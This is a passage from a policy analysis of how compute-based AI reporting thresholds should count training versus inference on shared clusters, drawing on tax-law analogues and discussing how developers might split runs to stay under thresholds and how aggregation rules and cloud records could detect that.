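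A regulator could also deem a fixed fraction of every mixed cluster's work to be training, without examining records. If the fraction were half, the largest error would be W/2 in either direction, the same as under predominant use, but without the jump at 50%. However, the rule would misstate nearly every company's training compute. It would assign the example company 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations, far below its true figure. A fairer version would let a company use the fixed fraction or prove its own, and tax authorities have offered choices of this kind. But companies would then prove their own share only when it was lower, so the fixed fraction would have to be high enough to give them a reason to keep records.

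Erben and colleagues propose an exemption for minor operations. A provider could leave techniques out of its detailed accounts if together they used less than 20% of total training compute. It would certify that they fell below this threshold without listing each one, but would keep documentation. The enforcement authority could still require the provider to count a technique that raised concerns about risk.

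They based the 20% on measurement error, rounding up the gap of about 18% that remained after they averaged their two estimates of compute. They argue that errors of this size matter little when thresholds are set in powers of ten. They write that even a 200% overestimate would only turn a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into one of 4 × 10²⁵, though that is a 100% overestimate.

The argument is weak for a model close to the threshold, because measurement error can go in either direction, whereas an exemption always lowers the total. If exempt items don't count, a model trained with almost 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations could stay under a 10²⁶ threshold, but the study isn't entirely clear on whether they count. It excuses minor operations from "detailed tracking requirements", which might mean only that the provider can estimate them roughly. But it says that techniques must count toward the threshold if the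 authority asks for them, which implies that the others need not.

The exemption would take the example company below the 10²⁶ threshold. On the test that Erben and colleagues propose, its training took 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations. Updates and rollouts together make up 18.6% of that, so the company could leave out both and declare 8.2 × 10²⁵. The authority's power to ask for missing items might not help, because a company below the threshold wouldn't have notified it. Applying the exemption at 10²⁶ is fair because the study recommends raising the EU's threshold to that level.

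A small share of compute can also make a large difference to a model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training of DeepSeek's R1, which used about a fifth of the model's compute, improved its reasoning disproportionately. An exemption based on compute could leave out most of such a stage.

A provider that used the exemption could be required to divide its declared total by 0.8, as though the omitted items had used the full 20%. This would still limit paperwork but remove the benefit of leaving items out. The example company's 8.2 × 10²⁵ would become 1.03 × 10²⁶, so it would have to either report or account for the smaller items properly. The study doesn't propose this adjustment, which would overstate the total of a company whose minor operations used very little compute, but such a company could avoid the adjustment by estimating that compute.

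### Burden, accuracy, auditability and stability

The whole-cluster rule is the easiest to apply because no one has to find out what the chips were doing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses having cloud providers track large amounts of inference, and describes this as more intrusive than checking only for a large training run, because someone would have to learn what the compute was used for. Any proportional rule for a mixed cluster has the same drawback.

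In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. That is about 330 hours each for 15 companies, the most it expected. The estimate is only a rough guide to the work involved in apportionment. It covers questions about security and safety tests as well as compute, and the proposal didn't require companies to divide a cluster, so apportionment would probably add to the hours.

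Developers already track much of what they would need. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute because compute is expensive, but they warn that these accounts may be less formal and harder to trace than a regulator would require. Most of the extra work is therefore documenting labels and keeping evidence for them.

Apportionment by operations is the most accurate rule when the measurements are good, but it is also the hardest to audit, because an outsider has to check the count and the label for every workload. Apportionment by hours requires the same labels but simpler measurements. Under the whole-cluster rule, an inspector needs only the total, or an upper limit based on the number of chips. Reserved machines are easy to count, but the inspector also has to check that training stayed on them.

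The rules also respond differently to growth in customer demand, which raises W and lowers s. Under the operations key these changes cancel out, so the count changes only when the amount of training does. Under the whole-cluster rule, gaining customers alone could push a company over the threshold. Under predominant use, it could take the company from a full count to zero. A company whose compute shifted towards customers as quickly as OpenAI's did between 2024 and 2025 could go from clearly covered to exempt within a year or two while training more than ever.

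A regulator can reduce this kind of movement without changing the allocation rule. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required a company that had reported to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing further to declare. A company near the threshold would therefore have stayed in contact with the department for nearly two years after its last reportable activity.

The case for bright lines is strongest when the reporting duty is light. If a company only has to tell the government that a cluster exists, reporting one unnecessarily does little harm, while missing a large run could do much more. A simple rule also gives the company fewer labels to dispute. Inference matters to risk too. *Beyond Training* describes how a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that needed 10²⁶ by making many attempts at each problem or reasoning for longer. A government worried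 about that may want to know about the whole cluster.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes measuring capability as a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. This would give inference some weight without treating it as training. But the regulator would still have to separate the two whenever their weights differed, so the allocation problem would remain.

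The strongest argument for apportionment is that laws with run triggers are about models. Two companies that do the same training should be treated the same, even if one also serves millions of customers from the same chips. Under a whole-cluster rule, that company could avoid having its inference counted as training only by separating its hardware, which would leave chips idle when demand shifted between training and inference. Erben and colleagues once thought that the largest clusters would mainly train models, since inference can run on smaller sites spread around the world. Most chips at Amazon's Project Rainier already do inference, so a large cluster is no longer good evidence of a large training run.

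### The running example

The table applies each rule to the example cluster, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The reserved-machines row assumes that pre-training had its own machines and all other work shared the rest.

| Rule | Calculation | Operations counted | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster | All work | 1.37 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Predominant use | Training is 78% of operations, so all work | 1.37 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
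| Reserved machines | Pre-training only | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Accelerator-hours | 72% of 1.37 × 10²⁶ | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Operations | 78% of 1.37 × 10²⁶ | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Energy | 72% to 78% of 1.37 × 10²⁶ | 9.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Depends on power readings |
| 20% exemption, on the test of Erben and colleagues | Pre-training only | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | No |

The hours and operations keys use the same labels and the same total but put the company on opposite sides of the threshold. Training takes 72% of the hours, and its chips run at 34% of peak on average, against 26% for the chips doing everything else. The hours key doesn't account for that difference, so it understates training by 7%, enough to put the company below the threshold.

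The energy result depends on power figures the company hasn't collected. The chips doing pre-training, updates and experiments run at 40% of peak and the others at 20%. If the busier chips draw at least 15% more power than the others, the energy key gives a total just above 10²⁶ and the company has to report. If they draw only 10% more, it doesn't have to.

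## How tax law divides mixed use, and what that shows

No AI reporting rule has been in force long enough to show whether bright lines or apportionment works better on mixed-use compute. Tax authorities have used both for decades on things that serve two purposes, such as a car driven for work and for pleasure.

### Electricity on one meter in Texas

Texas charges sales tax on electricity but exempts electricity used to run manufacturing equipment or to light, heat or cool a manufacturing area. Most factories also have offices, and one meter may serve both. Under the Texas Tax Code (current text on FindLaw), the electricity through such a meter is either all exempt or all taxable, depending on the predominant use. Of the four tax rules compared here, this is the closest match to a shared cluster, because the meter records only the total for both uses.

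The taxpayer must prove predominant use with a study covering twelve consecutive months. The study lists everything that draws power, when it runs, how much energy it uses and whether that use is taxable. An engineer certifies the study, and the owner certifies that the list is complete and the hours are correct. According to the Sales Tax Institute's *Texas requires predominant use study for exemption*, a business that claims the exemption without a study risks tax, interest and penalties on the full amount.

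*RTU, Inc. v. Hegar*, a 2022 appeal-court decision published by FindLaw, concerned such a claim. RTU makes cash-register tapes at a plant in Houston with a single meter. Its engineer studied the plant from July 2010 to June 2011 and found that 66.74% of the electricity went to exempt uses. RTU sought a refund of the $68,178.90 in sales tax it had paid on electricity from November 2007 to November 2011. If the mix was the same throughout, a proportional rule would have refunded about $45,500. That is about $22,700 less than a full refund under the bright line, which would have given a plant at 49% nothing.

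The Comptroller, the state's tax official, objected that printing other companies' advertisements on the backs of the tapes wasn't manufacturing, so the study had put some electricity in the wrong category. The Comptroller didn't argue that the engineer had misread the equipment. Texas courts resolve doubts about an exemption against the taxpayer, who must "clearly show" that it applies. RTU lost before the Comptroller and in the trial court, then won on appeal in January 2022, more than ten years after the last bill in dispute. A similar dispute could arise over rollouts, since even perfect operation counts wouldn't settle whether generating a rollout is training.

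Texas has no precedent for dividing compute itself. The same statute separately exempts electricity that certified data centres use directly to process, store and distribute data. Training and inference both process data, so a certified AI data centre would have no reason to separate them for this tax.

### Cars, phones and recapture

US income tax also has a 50% line, for "listed property", which the *Internal Revenue Code* defines as cars, other means of transport, and equipment of a kind that people generally use for entertainment or recreation. A business deducts the cost of such property over several years, in proportion to its business use. If business use exceeds 50%, the business can use a faster schedule. If business use is 50% or less in any year, the business has to use a slower schedule for that year and every later year, even if business use later rises above 50%.

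Crossing this line therefore mostly changes when the owner gets the deduction. An owner at 51% deducts 51% of the cost quickly, while one at 49% deducts 49% slowly. The jump is much smaller than in Texas because the 50% test determines the schedule, while apportionment determines the amount.

Tax law also adjusts for later changes in use, through recapture. Suppose an owner has deducted $12,000 on the faster schedule and business use then falls below half. If the slower schedule would have allowed $5,000 by then, the owner adds the $7,000 difference to that year's income and doesn't have to amend earlier returns. A compute rule could work the same way. A developer might leave the operations used to generate a batch of stored outputs out of a model's total because the outputs were for a product test, then train on them six months later. It would add those operations to the total at that point,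 without having to correct its earlier reports.

Under a regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, the owner must be able to substantiate the use. The Code also limits what owners can label business use. For example, leasing a car to someone who owns more than 5% of the business doesn't count, and an employee's use counts only if it is for the employer's convenience and a condition of the job.

Congress added mobile phones to the list of property that requires usage records in 1989, removed them in 2010, and removed computers in 2017. This suggests that it twice decided the records weren't worth keeping for a whole class of equipment. Congress gave no reasons in the amendments, but a likely one is that nearly everyone with a work phone also made private calls on it and hardly anyone wanted to log them. This is weaker evidence against apportioning compute than it looks, because a cluster's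 scheduler logs every job automatically, while a driver has to write down each trip.

### Value-added tax on shared costs

In the UK, a business that charges value-added tax (VAT) on its sales can normally recover the VAT it paid on its purchases, but normally not on purchases it uses for exempt sales, which carry no VAT. A business with both kinds of sale has to divide the VAT on its costs between them, following *Partial exemption (VAT Notice 706)*, guidance from the tax authority, HMRC.

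The business begins with direct attribution. It recovers all the VAT on purchases that it uses, or intends to use, only for taxed sales, and none of the VAT on purchases only for exempt sales. The formula applies only to the remaining shared costs. The standard method divides these in proportion to the value of taxed and exempt sales, and an annual adjustment corrects the result.

In HMRC's example, a business paid £12,500 of VAT on purchases for taxed sales, £7,500 on purchases for exempt sales and £15,000 on shared costs. Its taxed sales were £135,000, including £20,000 for a machine it no longer needed, and its exempt sales were £55,000. HMRC leaves out the machine, because a one-off sale would distort the ratio, and divides the other £115,000 of taxed sales by total sales of £170,000. That gives 68% after rounding up, so the business recovers £10,200 of the VAT on shared costs plus the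 £12,500 on purchases for taxed sales, or £22,700 in all. If HMRC had included the machine, the share would have been 72%.

Several details of this system would suit compute:

- **Provisional shares.** During the year, a business can use last year's percentage and correct it at the end. A developer that has to forecast its training share could do the same.
- **Precision that depends on size.** Most businesses round the percentage up to a whole number. Those with more than £400,000 of VAT on shared costs a month must work to two decimal places.
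- **An override.** If the standard method doesn't fairly reflect use and the result is wrong by more than £50,000, the business has to correct it. Smaller errors also count if they exceed both £25,000 and half of the VAT on shared costs.

Dividing shared costs by sales wouldn't work for compute, because training brings in no sales and every shared cost would be assigned to serving customers. HMRC recognises that a sales-based split can fail in similar ways, such as when large transactions use few of the shared costs, and lets a business propose its own "special method". This could be based on staff time, floor area or the number of transactions. HMRC suggests that the least burdensome accurate method is often the one in the company's internal cost accounts, which for an AI developer would be its compute accounts.

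The business needs HMRC's written approval and has to declare that its method is fair. If the person who signed the declaration knew, or should have known, that it was wrong, HMRC can correct the results back to the day the method took effect. If the method doesn't cover some new kind of cost, the business divides that cost according to actual use until it agrees a new method. An AI regulator could treat a new training technique in the same way.

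Most of the legal disputes are again over what a cost was for, rather than over the arithmetic. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that direct attribution requires a "direct and immediate link" between a cost and a sale, and that the phrase has produced significant litigation.

Even this proportional system has an all-or-nothing threshold. A business whose VAT on purchases for exempt sales averages no more than £625 a month, or £7,500 a year, can recover all of it if it also passes a 50% test. At £7,501 it recovers none. According to HMRC's *Partial Exemption principles*, a business usually has to complete the whole calculation before it can tell whether it qualifies, so the rule saves less work than one might expect. The magazine Tax Adviser gives the example of a property company that recovers 75% of the £5,000 of VAT on its overheads. The company has to add the remaining £1,250 to the £3,500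 of VAT on repairs to its exempt properties before it learns that the total, £4,750, is under the limit.

### A fixed quarter for software research

The United States gives companies a tax credit for research, but the credit generally excludes software developed for a company's own administration unless the software is highly innovative. Much modern software has both internal and outside uses, such as a stock-control system that also lets suppliers check orders. The IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2016) contains the final rules for this "dual function" software.

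Tax law presumes that dual function software is internal unless the company shows otherwise. If the company can identify parts that serve only outsiders, the spending on those parts can qualify in full. For the mixed remainder, a safe harbour lets the company count 25% of the spending if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of the use. It can measure use by any objective, reasonable method within its industry, such as processing time or data transferred.

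A company that spends $1 million on a mixed system can therefore count nothing if it expects 9% outside use, $250,000 if it expects 10%, and still only $250,000 if it expects 60%. The fixed 25% share overstates outside use by up to 15 percentage points and understates it by up to 75.

Companies objected to this during the consultation. One argued that if they had to document expected use anyway, they should be able to count the share they documented. Another pointed out that most taxpayers don't track which parts of their software deal with outsiders. Others said that internal and outside functions can't always be separated, or that the steps in the safe harbour might cost more than it was worth. The IRS kept the rule and replied that the safe harbour was optional, so companies that found it burdensome didn't have to use it. These complaints are the most direct evidence on compliance cost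 in any of the four schemes, but they come from companies with a tax credit at stake and don't estimate the hours involved.

Companies also asked the IRS to judge the software's use when it was finished, since plans change during development. The IRS insisted on judging by the use expected at the start of development, because Congress meant the credit to encourage research, not to reward it afterwards. That reason doesn't apply to compute reporting, which has to cover what a developer did as well as what it planned. A developer that starts with an inference project may end up with a training run.

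### When detail is worth its cost

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow gave the classic account of these trade-offs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He separates two choices that lawmakers often confuse: how detailed a law should be, and whether officials fix its content before people act, which makes it a rule, or afterwards, which makes it a standard. The Texas 50% test is a simple rule, the VAT formula is a complicated rule, and HMRC's requirement that a method be "fair and reasonable" is a standard.

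Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to work out the answers in advance, but standards take more work to use, because each person has to predict how an official will apply them and each official has to decide afresh. The choice between them therefore depends largely on how often the law will apply. Writing a detailed rule makes sense if thousands of people will face the same question, but may not if the question comes up twice a decade. Detail fits a law more closely to the harm it targets, but also makes the law harder to learn and to prove compliance with, so it is worth adding only if the better fit outweighs those burdens.

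This reasoning favours a standard for each company's overall method and fixed rules for labelling individual jobs. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its 2024 thresholds, so a regulator could agree a method with each one, much as HMRC approves special methods. But a developer classifies thousands of jobs, and an engineer submitting one can't predict what a regulator will find reasonable.

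Kaplow's comparison treats compliance costs as public information, which is its weak point here. Only the developer knows how hard it would be to separate its rollouts from its customer inference. Under a flexible standard, it can exaggerate the difficulty and ask for a looser method, and a regulator can't easily prove it wrong. A fixed rule leaves less room for this, so it may be better even when it applies to very few companies.

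### Sudden jumps in legal effect

Kaplow's argument is mainly about cost, while the legal scholar Adam Kolber is concerned with what happens to someone who lands just on the wrong side of a line. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) builds on a distinction from his 2014 article *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*. A law is smooth if a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. A law is bumpy if a tiny change in the input can cause a large one in the output, as with an ordinary light switch.

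Kolber accepts that the law must draw difficult lines but argues that their effects needn't be so dramatic. Someone who barely crosses into criminality could receive a correspondingly light sentence. Bumps also magnify mistakes, because a small error about where someone stands relative to a line can change the whole outcome. The predominant-use rule in Texas is very bumpy, while the standard VAT method is smooth except at its small-amounts limit.

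Eisenberg observes in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* that criminal law is full of such jumps, even though fairness and proportionality seem to call for smooth relationships. There are practical reasons to keep some of them. A smooth law requires measuring everyone accurately, since every small difference changes the result, while a bright line requires accuracy only near the line. Smoothing is also difficult when a duty depends on several conditions. California's heavier duties apply only when a developer meets both the 10²⁶-operation and $500 million revenue thresholds, so a gradual rule for compute would still leave a jump at the revenue line.

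Kolber's argument applies more to the reporting duty than to how compute is counted, because even an apportioned count either meets the threshold or doesn't. To remove the jump from no duty to a full one, a regulator would have to make the duty itself increase with compute, for example by requiring a one-line notice at half the threshold and a full report above it. The EU roughly does this, with lighter duties from 10²³ and heavier ones from 10²⁵.

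### Where the comparison fails

The amount of tax owed varies with the share, but whether a developer must report usually doesn't. In HMRC's example, an error of one percentage point costs either the taxpayer or HMRC £150, whatever the true share. The same error has no effect on the duty of a developer far from the threshold. For the example company, an error of four points in the training share would also have no effect, but an error of five would remove the duty to report. Tax authorities therefore have a reason to make every business calculate its share, whereas an AI regulator needs a careful calculation only from the few developers whose totals could fall on either side of the threshold.

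Those developers can also afford it. RTU fought through every stage over $68,178.90, and a company of that size has to consider the cost of an engineer's study. Anthropic spends billions of dollars a year on compute, so even a large team of compute accountants would add very little to its costs. The simplicity that protects small taxpayers is worth much less here. However, such companies can also afford long disputes over labels.

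In all four tax schemes, the business is claiming a refund, a credit or a faster deduction, so it has a reason to collect evidence and loses money if the evidence is poor. A developer under a reporting threshold, however, gains nothing by showing that its compute was training. Putting the burden of proof on the company therefore works only if the rule presumes that the compute was training and lets the company prove otherwise.

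Tax authorities mostly determine use year by year, but a run trigger counts all the compute that went into a model, however long that took. If a cluster spent 45% of its operations on training in each of two successive years, an annual 50% test could leave out both years, even though their combined training compute might be enough for a reportable model.

### The running example

The company can apply each tax scheme to its cluster as though the scheme were a compute rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

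Under the Texas rule, the result depends on how the cluster is metered. If one meter covers the whole cluster, training is 78% of operations on the European Commission's reading, so all the work counts as training. If pre-training has its own meter, training is 44% of operations and 46% of accelerator-hours on the meter for everything else. An electricity study would probably also put training below half, so nothing on that second meter counts as training.

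Recapture matters if the company starts from the narrow reading, which counts only pre-training and updates. If it later continues training a model produced in its experiments, it adds back as much as 1.37 × 10²⁵ operations and passes the threshold.

Under the VAT approach, rollouts and private synthetic data count in full because the company uses them only for training. Experiments and evaluations might be treated as overheads that benefit both training and customer service. Training has no sales, so these overheads would be split in proportion to operations, and 87% of them would count. The VAT approach therefore counts work that the Commission leaves out.

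Under the research-credit rule, the company counts the work that is plainly training plus a quarter of the mixed remainder. It can count that quarter because rollouts and synthetic data make up 36% of the remainder, well above the 10% minimum.

| Tax scheme | Calculation | Operations counted | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas electricity, one meter | All work | 1.37 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Texas electricity, separate meter for pre-training | Pre-training only | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
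| Listed property, before recapture | Pre-training and updates | 8.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Listed property, after recapture | The same, plus experiments | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| VAT | All work used only for training, plus 87% of experiments and evaluations | 1.19 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Research credit | Pre-training and updates, plus 25% of the rest | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The research-credit figure exceeds the threshold by less than 1%, and a fixed fraction of 23% would have put the company below it. The two Texas rows differ by 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, although the chips did the same work in both.

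## Jobs split to stay under a threshold, and rules that add them up

Under the Texas electricity rule, the example company would have to report if it had one meter but not if it had two, which gives it a reason to install a second. Compute structuring means splitting or relabelling work to stay under a threshold. Rule-makers respond with aggregation rules, which add separate jobs together and compare the total with the threshold.

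### What an operator gains

A developer that keeps a run under a threshold avoids the duties that come with crossing it, such as evaluating the model under EU rules or publishing a plan for catastrophic risks under California's. Avoiding paperwork alone would rarely justify splitting a large run, because the engineering takes far more work than the few hundred hours a year that the Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to take each company. Splitting has a larger benefit when crossing the threshold would bring outside scrutiny that the developer wants to avoid.

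Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three forms of structuring. A developer can train in stages, so that each job starts from the partly trained parameters of the one before. It can spread one run over several accounts or cloud providers, which train copies of the model in parallel and exchange updates. Or it can disguise training as something else, such as inference or a weather simulation. They consider training in stages the most straightforward, because it hardly changes the technical work. A company could also give each part to a separate legal entity, or classify a training job as an experiment.

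Developers often split training runs for reasons other than avoiding a threshold. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, and they expect power shortages to lead other developers to do the same. Long runs also restart from saved copies after hardware failures, so most of them are sequences of jobs. A rule that treated every split run as suspect would therefore flag much of the industry.

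### The cash-reporting comparison

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A bank must add together the transactions it knows one person made, or had made on their behalf, in a single business day. Since 1986, it has been a federal crime to break up transactions to avoid the report, even if the money was legally obtained. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, so prosecutors now need only prove that the defendant meant to evade the report.

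The adding-up rule applies without proof of motive, but only to transactions at one bank on one day. The offence of splitting transactions to avoid reporting can cover several banks over several weeks, but it requires evidence of that purpose. Banks must also report suspicious transactions from $5,000, so the authorities learn of some smaller payments too.

The compute laws in the EU and the American states add up the compute used to train one model, without restarting the count each day. They appear to have no equivalent of the structuring offence, which bans splitting cash transactions to avoid a report. A divided run passes the threshold if its parts add up to enough compute, whatever the developer's reason for dividing it. An offence based on purpose would help with deliberate evasion that the adding-up rule misses, but it would be a poor substitute for that rule because a developer could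 usually attribute the split to a shortage of power or chips.

### Clustering under thresholds

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number just below that size. They estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) later traced much of the spike at 49 to firms that under-reported their workforce. The second finding is more worrying for compute, because developers also report their own totals and changing a label is easier than training a smaller model.

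The closest evidence from AI concerns chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, under the limit. The redesign was public and legal. A year later, the government dropped the link-speed test.

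There is no comparable evidence for training runs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 known models were above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and none was above 10²⁶. With so few models, a spike just below a threshold would be hard to see. Outside estimates of training compute are also too rough to show one, since the two standard formulas differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how likely developers are to attempt structuring.

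### What a rule can add up

| What the rule adds up | Where it appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Run trigger in the 2024 Commerce proposal | Training in stages |
| One cluster | Capacity trigger in the same proposal | Sites joined by slower links |
| One customer | Seferis and Fist's method | Customers with a common owner; developers with their own chips |
| One corporate group | State laws, for revenue only | Independent partners |
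| One model | EU, California, New York and Illinois | Training of other models that taught this one |

Pistillo and Villalobos show how a per-run rule fails. If a developer with a model just below the threshold wants a better one, training it from scratch would cross the threshold, but continuing to train the old model may keep each run below it. They wrote about Executive Order 14110, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, and proposed counting it once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They chose that level because performance rises by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once fine-tuning reaches 14.4%. But developers could also keep their fine-tuning under 15%. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 14% of fine-tuning has used 1.03 × 10²⁶ in total, but the exemption would leave it below a threshold of 10²⁶. The state laws avoid this by counting all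 the developer's fine-tuning.

A per-cluster rule depends on how the machines are connected, and the Commerce proposal counted only machines joined by fast links. Newer training methods can reduce the traffic between sites, often by a factor of up to 500 according to Kryś and colleagues, so several sites could train one model without counting as one cluster.

Adding up compute by customer requires knowing who the customer is. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of the identity data that cloud providers collect, such as names and internet addresses, but can hardly alter billing records of the chips and hours they used. They suggest checking the largest customers much as banks check high-risk clients, including by finding the "beneficial owner", the person or company that ultimately controls the account.

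Adding up compute across a corporate group would catch a run divided among subsidiaries. California counts affiliates' revenue in its company-size test, but its compute definition refers to the work of "the developer", which leaves room to argue about whether a subsidiary's compute counts. Casper and colleagues would count several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, which would cover independent companies too. But a group total would also combine unrelated models. Two subsidiaries that each trained a separate model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would have to report under a 10²⁶ group threshold, although neither model reached it.

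Under British VAT rules, if people split a business so that each part stays below the turnover at which it must register, the tax authority, HMRC, can direct that the parts count as one. HMRC must show that the parts have close financial, economic and organisational links. The direction doesn't apply to earlier periods, so the owners keep the tax they saved before it took effect. An AI regulator with a similar power would need its directions to apply from the start of training, or a developer could finish a run before any direction took effect.

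### Merged weights and the one-third rule

The European Commission's guidance for companies adds up compute by model. Every version that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run counts as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. Work that someone else does on the provider's behalf also counts toward that model. Training in stages or through a contractor therefore doesn't restart the count. The guidelines also require a provider whose estimate is below 10²⁵ to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

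Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. Under this broad definition, a new version of an old model is legally the same model, so the Commission accepts that the transitional period may still cover a current release. This gives developers a reason to keep building on old pre-training runs until August 2027.

The compute used to train parameters still counts after a merge, so a provider can't lower its total by training several small models and combining them. The European Commission also counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a provider starts training from.

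When another company modifies the model, the one-third rule applies instead. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changed the model, and the fraction is only an indicator of that. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

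If a modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, the fallback is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't. Secrecy by the original developer can therefore make the rule stricter for modifiers. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the actual training compute would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the fallback.

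The Commission hasn't specified whether the compute used in successive modifications should be added together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes this gap and advises companies to track their modifications continuously, because the Commission emphasises cumulative compute and the model's whole life. The advice is sensible, and adding modifications together is also the better rule. If each were counted separately, eight successive modifications, each using just under a third of the compute behind the model it started from, would multiply the total compute by about ten without making anyone a provider.

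Even a single modification can take a model over the systemic-risk threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another modifies it using 2.9 × 10²⁴ more. The total is 1.19 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. But the first company's own model stayed below it, and the second company used only 32% of the original compute, so by the Commission's indicator neither has to notify. The Commission could still designate the model, or decide that the change was significant anyway.

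California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 used a fixed number instead of a fraction. Fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, close to the Commission's third, but 3% for one trained with 10²⁷. A fixed number is easier to apply because a modifier doesn't need to know the original compute, but as models grow, it captures proportionally smaller modifications.

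### What exclusions encourage

Developers have a reason to move work into any category that a threshold excludes. The example company would have to move only about 6% of its training compute, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations, into experiments to bring its total on the Commission's reading from 1.06 × 10²⁶ to below 10²⁶. The change would be hard to notice from the totals, since some companies use far more compute for experiments than for final runs. An auditor would do better to check whether any parameters or data from the experiments went into the final model, because the Commission excludes compute only when its sole contribution to the model is what people learned from it.

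Excluding public synthetic data creates a different incentive. If the example company published its synthetic data, its total would fall to 1.01 × 10²⁶, still above the threshold. If the Commission also treated rollouts as synthetic data, publishing them too would lower the total to 8.9 × 10²⁵, without any change to the model or its training. Publication has some public benefit, since others can use the data. But the Commission excludes public synthetic data because synthetic data is hard to recognise, and that reason hardly applies to a company that generated the data itself.

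Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute behind openly available resources, unless the developer released them within, for example, six months before the model's development began. Without this exception, a developer could publish a partly trained model and then continue training it with the count reset to zero. Six months is longer than the roughly 100 days that Seferis and Fist give as typical for a frontier run, but a developer could still wait six months before continuing. Always counting the developer's own releases would prevent this, but would require keeping records for longer.

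They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none, so a developer can lower one total by raising the other. New York's first version applied only to models that exceeded both thresholds, so a developer could avoid the duties by staying under either one.

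### Detecting split runs from cloud records

Adding up compute by model works only if someone knows which jobs built the model. Seferis and Fist propose a way for cloud providers to identify the likely jobs without reading customers' code. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each knows its customers and logs their operations and network traffic, and that providers report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. They aim to slow evasion enough that a developer would need at least three years to train a frontier model unnoticed, by which time others would have moved ahead.

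The procedure begins with one job at a time:

1. The customer declares what the job is for. If the answer is training, the provider labels it "training".
2. Otherwise, the provider checks the job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines against three limits. It calculates the operations at the chips' peak rate.
3. A job over all three limits is "training", a job over one or two is "potentially training", and a job under all three is "non-training".

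For a legal threshold of 10²⁶, they suggest a screening level of 10²⁴ in the second step. If someone divided a reportable run into as many as 100 equal parts, each part would still reach that level. They think disguising a job doesn't help much, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs.

The provider or regulator then adds up each customer's suspect jobs over every period between the first start and the last finish. It sums jobs that ran one after another, since they could be stages of one run; it sums jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, which it estimates from the size of frontier models and the expected number of updates. It also sums combinations of sequential and simultaneous jobs. If any total reaches 10²⁶ operations, or the combined rate exceeds the limit on operations per second,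 the customer goes to inspection.

The low screening level would catch a great deal of ordinary work. About 390 H100s running at their peak rate reach 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, which costs between $420,000 and $840,000 at Denain and Wu's rental prices. A modest chatbot service would therefore count as "potentially training" within a month, and one running on only 32 chips would do so within a year.

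A "potentially training" label alone doesn't lead to an inspection, but exceeding the limit on operations per second would. Seferis and Fist want that limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. For 10²⁶ operations over three years, the limit would be about 1,070 H100s at peak performance, so a company serving customers from 1,100 chips would exceed it on the first day. They accept false alarms because few companies can pay for frontier training, which they estimate costs about $100 million. But renting 1,100 chips for a year costs between $14 million and $29 million, so inspectors would have to visit many more companies than the few that can pay for frontier training.

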